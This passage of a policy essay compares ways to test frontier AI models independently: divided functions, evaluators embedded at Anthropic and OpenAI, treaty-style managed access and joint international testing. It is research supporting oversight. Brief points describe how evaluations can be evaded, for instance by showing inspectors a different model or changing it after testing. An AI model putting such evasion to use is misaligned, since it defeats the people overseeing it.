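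The evaluator could let two or three outside experts with security clearances read the secret record and publish one sentence on whether the official summary was fair. This would reveal no test items and would catch a softened conclusion that an inspector might not recognise. The reviewers would need the original test plan and raw results, because the summary could match an internal report that someone had already softened. They would also need protection against losing their clearances. The executive branch grants and can revoke clearances, and courts have been reluctant to interfere since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), so officials could remove an inconvenient reviewer without formally dismissing anyone.

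## Designs that address several risks at once

Some designs try to deal with access, influence and secrecy together by changing who does each part of the work or where they do it. A narrower safeguard can leave some of these problems unsolved. For example, an outside expert with a security clearance might notice that officials had softened a finding, but could do nothing if a developer refused to submit its next model.

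Two papers provide useful criteria for judging these designs. Kalkar and colleagues want rule-making bodies to leave testing to others, testers to answer to a separate overseer, and the companies that pay to have no control over the results. They also want a finding to serve as evidence for someone else's decision, not as a verdict. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computers and model access it runs on. An evaluator that writes the questions but can't run the model has to trust whoever does. In the African evaluation projects they studied, control over design alone never gave a team more than partial independence, though they note that this follows partly from how they define independence.

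### Dividing the work between several bodies

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. Tillipman would divide this work. The Commerce Department's testing centre would publish a common standard and method. The NSA would describe the secret threats in a confidential annex but would not control the decision. Accredited outside testers would run the tests at several secure sites, so that no single institution held every developer's unreleased models.

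A developer could read the public standard and prepare the right access before testing began. An accredited team would test the model with its safeguards off, and its cleared members would add questions based on the annex. The developer wouldn't see those questions, but it would know what the final label meant and could challenge a mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that four federally funded research centres, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, could do the testing. NIST would publish the criteria for "trusted partners". One weakness is that the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre, which would therefore be checking its own sponsor's judgement.

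Tillipman doesn't say who would pay private testers. If each developer hired its own, testers would have a reason to please their customers. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose a compulsory fund, with an administrator who chooses the tester and pays for completed work regardless of the findings. A developer could object to a tester with a documented conflict of interest but couldn't pick a replacement. The idea has a precedent, since American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. The industry could still lobby over the size of the fees.

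Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the overseer, and publishing a short statement of what the tester examined, the overall result and its limits. The tester could report "insufficient evidence" as a result, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding documents.

Spreading tests over several sites limits what a thief could take from any one site, but it also creates more places to attack. The annex involves a similar tradeoff. If many testers have clearances, many people will know which attacks the government fears, but if few do, the NSA will end up running the hardest tests itself and the division will be mostly nominal.

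This design is most likely to fail through political control. NIST, the NSA and the Defense Department, which would designate the research centres, all answer to the president. The White House officials who halted the testing centre's reports in June 2026 could have halted a published standard just as easily. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the overseer needn't be a government agency, since a private non-profit already accredits American engineering degrees. They also admit that many of the bodies their system needs don't exist yet.

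Legislators have begun to put parts of these designs into law. SB 813, a California law passed in September 2026, lets the state recognise independent verification organisations but does not require developers to use them. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

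### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a finished model can miss dangers that arise while the company is still building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem began much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by sending prompts to a model.

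In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". In the principles it published that month, OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

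A dispute over publishing soon followed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

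Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first result, shows how the compromise on publishing works in practice. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, which is much better than a company-approved verdict.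 But the public can't check most of METR's reasons, so it has to trust METR much as it would have to trust a government that classified its evidence.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the team can talk freely only to pre-approved staff. A safety researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

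Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also lets the company keep an accurate but embarrassing remark out of the report. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

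Neither company has named a government body among its evaluators. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute in the same month that it promised outsiders employee-like access. The European Commission can legally demand access as deep as an employee's, but had not announced any use of that power by late November.

Inspectors at American nuclear plants have much stronger rights than these evaluators. Federal rules give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors "unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees, and forbid the plant from warning staff that an inspector is coming.

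| | Transluce at OpenAI | Resident inspector at a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | An agreement, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more | Federal regulation |
| Scope | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Any part of the plant, subject to normal safety and security rules |
| Choice of staff | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | The NRC |
| Length | Six weeks | Several years at one plant, up to a fixed limit |
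| Payment | No fee from OpenAI, which covers computing, devices and workspace | Government salary, with most of the NRC's budget coming from compulsory industry fees |
| Publication | Transluce, after redactions and with no results on internal-only models | The NRC, with exceptions for security |

Transluce has some protection if OpenAI refuses it access. It will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But if OpenAI ended the arrangement, Transluce could only complain, whereas a plant that shut out its resident inspector would violate its licence.

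A state evaluator could gain a lot from working inside a developer, since it could study the training process without moving the weights. Any remaining leaks would mostly come from what its staff remembered or wrote down. Some of the proposed precautions would suit it badly. For example, if no one could work at two developers at once, an evaluator covering five companies would need five teams. It would still need its own secure site for classified questions and a time limit on each placement.

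Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Less obviously, the evaluators could gradually become part of the company's own safety staff. Goodfire, for example, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

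### A warning from the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, goes further and lets manufacturers' own employees do part of its checking. With its authorisation, companies such as Boeing appoint and pay staff who approve designs on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

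The 737 MAX showed how this can go wrong. Boeing had added software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA officials who set pilot training learned of the extension only after the first crash. Boeing later admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

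A US House committee found that some Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had known about problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". In 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who holds these posts and prohibited interference with the employees' work.

Embedded AI evaluators are better placed than these employees because the developer doesn't employ them, but they face a similar danger if the developer controls what they are told. A model can change after a test, just as Boeing's software changed after the FAA first heard about it, and an evaluator who isn't told will vouch for an outdated version. The developer should therefore be required to report changes, and someone outside the company should check that it does.

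The case suggests that a government should have its own staff check the riskiest and newest features. For AI, that would mean using a developer's test results for routine updates but running separate tests after a large jump in ability. The case doesn't prove that governments should never delegate. American airlines had a very good safety record during decades of delegation, and a government with too few experts may do worse by pretending to check everything.

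### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms inspectors have long had to examine sites full of secrets that are none of their business. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which members' contributions fund. The treaty's rules on managed access let the inspected state protect unrelated secrets:

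- It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
- It can limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists or what those chemicals break down into.
- It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of entering all of them.

The inspected state then has to make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For instance, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received. It goes to all member states, though not normally to the public.

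It matters that the inspectors choose the buildings. Suppose they may enter five of a site's 20 buildings. If they choose at random, they have a 25% chance of entering a single building that contains illegal work, and about a 72% chance of entering at least one of four such buildings. Random sampling is therefore better at finding a large programme than a small one.

AI evaluators could borrow several of these rules. A developer could hide customers' names and the details of its training methods but let the evaluator choose which records of the model's behaviour to read. If it refused to let the evaluator fine-tune the model, it would have to offer an alternative, such as running the evaluator's training examples itself while the evaluator watched. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar process for access disputes, in which a company that objected to a request would propose an alternative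 and an independent arbiter would make a binding decision. The requirement to report on cooperation would be easy to copy, and readers would then know when a reassuring result came from a restricted test.

The analogy doesn't hold for the weights themselves. A chemical company can usually hide a valuable process and still show that it isn't making nerve gas, because these are separate activities. In a model, the same weights contain both the commercial value and any dangerous ability, so the developer can't hide the first while letting evaluators inspect the second. Someone with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The redactions in METR's report suggest that the overlap extends to information about how a company does its research.

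A model is also easier to steal than a chemical reactor, because inspectors could copy it onto a portable drive. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, whereas a laboratory can test a sample for a known list of chemicals. A developer could also show inspectors one model and use another, which is harder to do with a factory. Managed access therefore suits training records, company procedures and interviews better than the weights, for which evaluators need technical controls such as restricted interfaces or secure hardware.

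No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the treaty since 1997, so the procedure has never been tested in a real dispute. Governments may hold back because they expect retaliation or don't want to reveal what their spies know. A right to inspect an AI developer could go unused for similar reasons.

### Joint testing by several countries

A government finds it harder to suppress a result if another government's testers have it too. In joint testing, each state evaluator usually pays for its own work, and the partners agree on tests and share results. A second team can also catch mistakes. If two institutes each had a 30% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 9% of the time. That figure would be higher if the institutes used the same questions and had the same short testing window.

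The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues traced what each of the ten members did in them. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Australia ran its own tests in the two later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the last one. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

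In the July 2025 exercise, Kenya's researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test material into Kiswahili, but the lead institute ran the tasks and scored them with its own tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan researchers were best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues caution that the records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative.

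A partner that only translates questions and signs the report gives little protection against political control, because it can't tell whether the lead institute left something out. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have its own access to the model and computing power, and the right to publish separately. This would let the partners check each other, but it would also give more people access to the developer's secrets, and after a leak, the developer might not know which country was responsible.

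Developers could limit this danger by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving each institute a separate account. The institutes could also share scores without sharing their classified questions. But a partner would then have to accept some scores on trust, and the developer might still see the questions.

The network's exercises don't show whether this would work for a secret model, because the 2024 pilot used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. The better precedents are the tests that Britain and the United States, two close allies, ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Joint findings have also been published despite a political restriction at least once, in the case of Kimi K3, though American officials had little reason to object to those findings.

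Joint testing fails when a developer or its home government refuses to include the foreign partner. The US order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and three months later the UK institute lost its early access. Most leading closed models are American, so the US government can decide how much other countries take part in testing.

### How the designs compare

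Some of these designs would work better together. An embedded team could use the treaty's rule that a company must offer an alternative when it refuses access, and a public standard could specify what the team should see. Joint testing would be hard to combine with a classified annex, because governments rarely share their most sensitive questions even with allies. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above. No government has yet tried any of these designs in full on a frontier model.

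| Design | Depth of access | Industry capture | Political control | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided functions | Potentially deep, but it needs an agreement or law to secure access | Low if a compulsory fund pays the testers, high if developers choose them | High if one government controls every part | More sites to attack, though no site has to hold everything |
| Evaluators inside companies | Deepest for training and procedures, poor for classified tests | High while the developer controls access, staff approval and redactions | Low for private evaluators, unchanged for state ones | Low risk to weights, higher risk that staff carry secrets to rivals |
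| Managed access | Good for records and procedures, weak for the model itself | Moderate, or low if an outside arbiter rules on refusals | Moderate, since governments may avoid requesting inspections | Low for unrelated secrets, with little protection for weights |
| Joint testing | As deep as the developer and its home government allow | Moderate, since developers can exclude some partners | Lowest, if each partner can run the model and publish | Highest, because several governments hold secrets |
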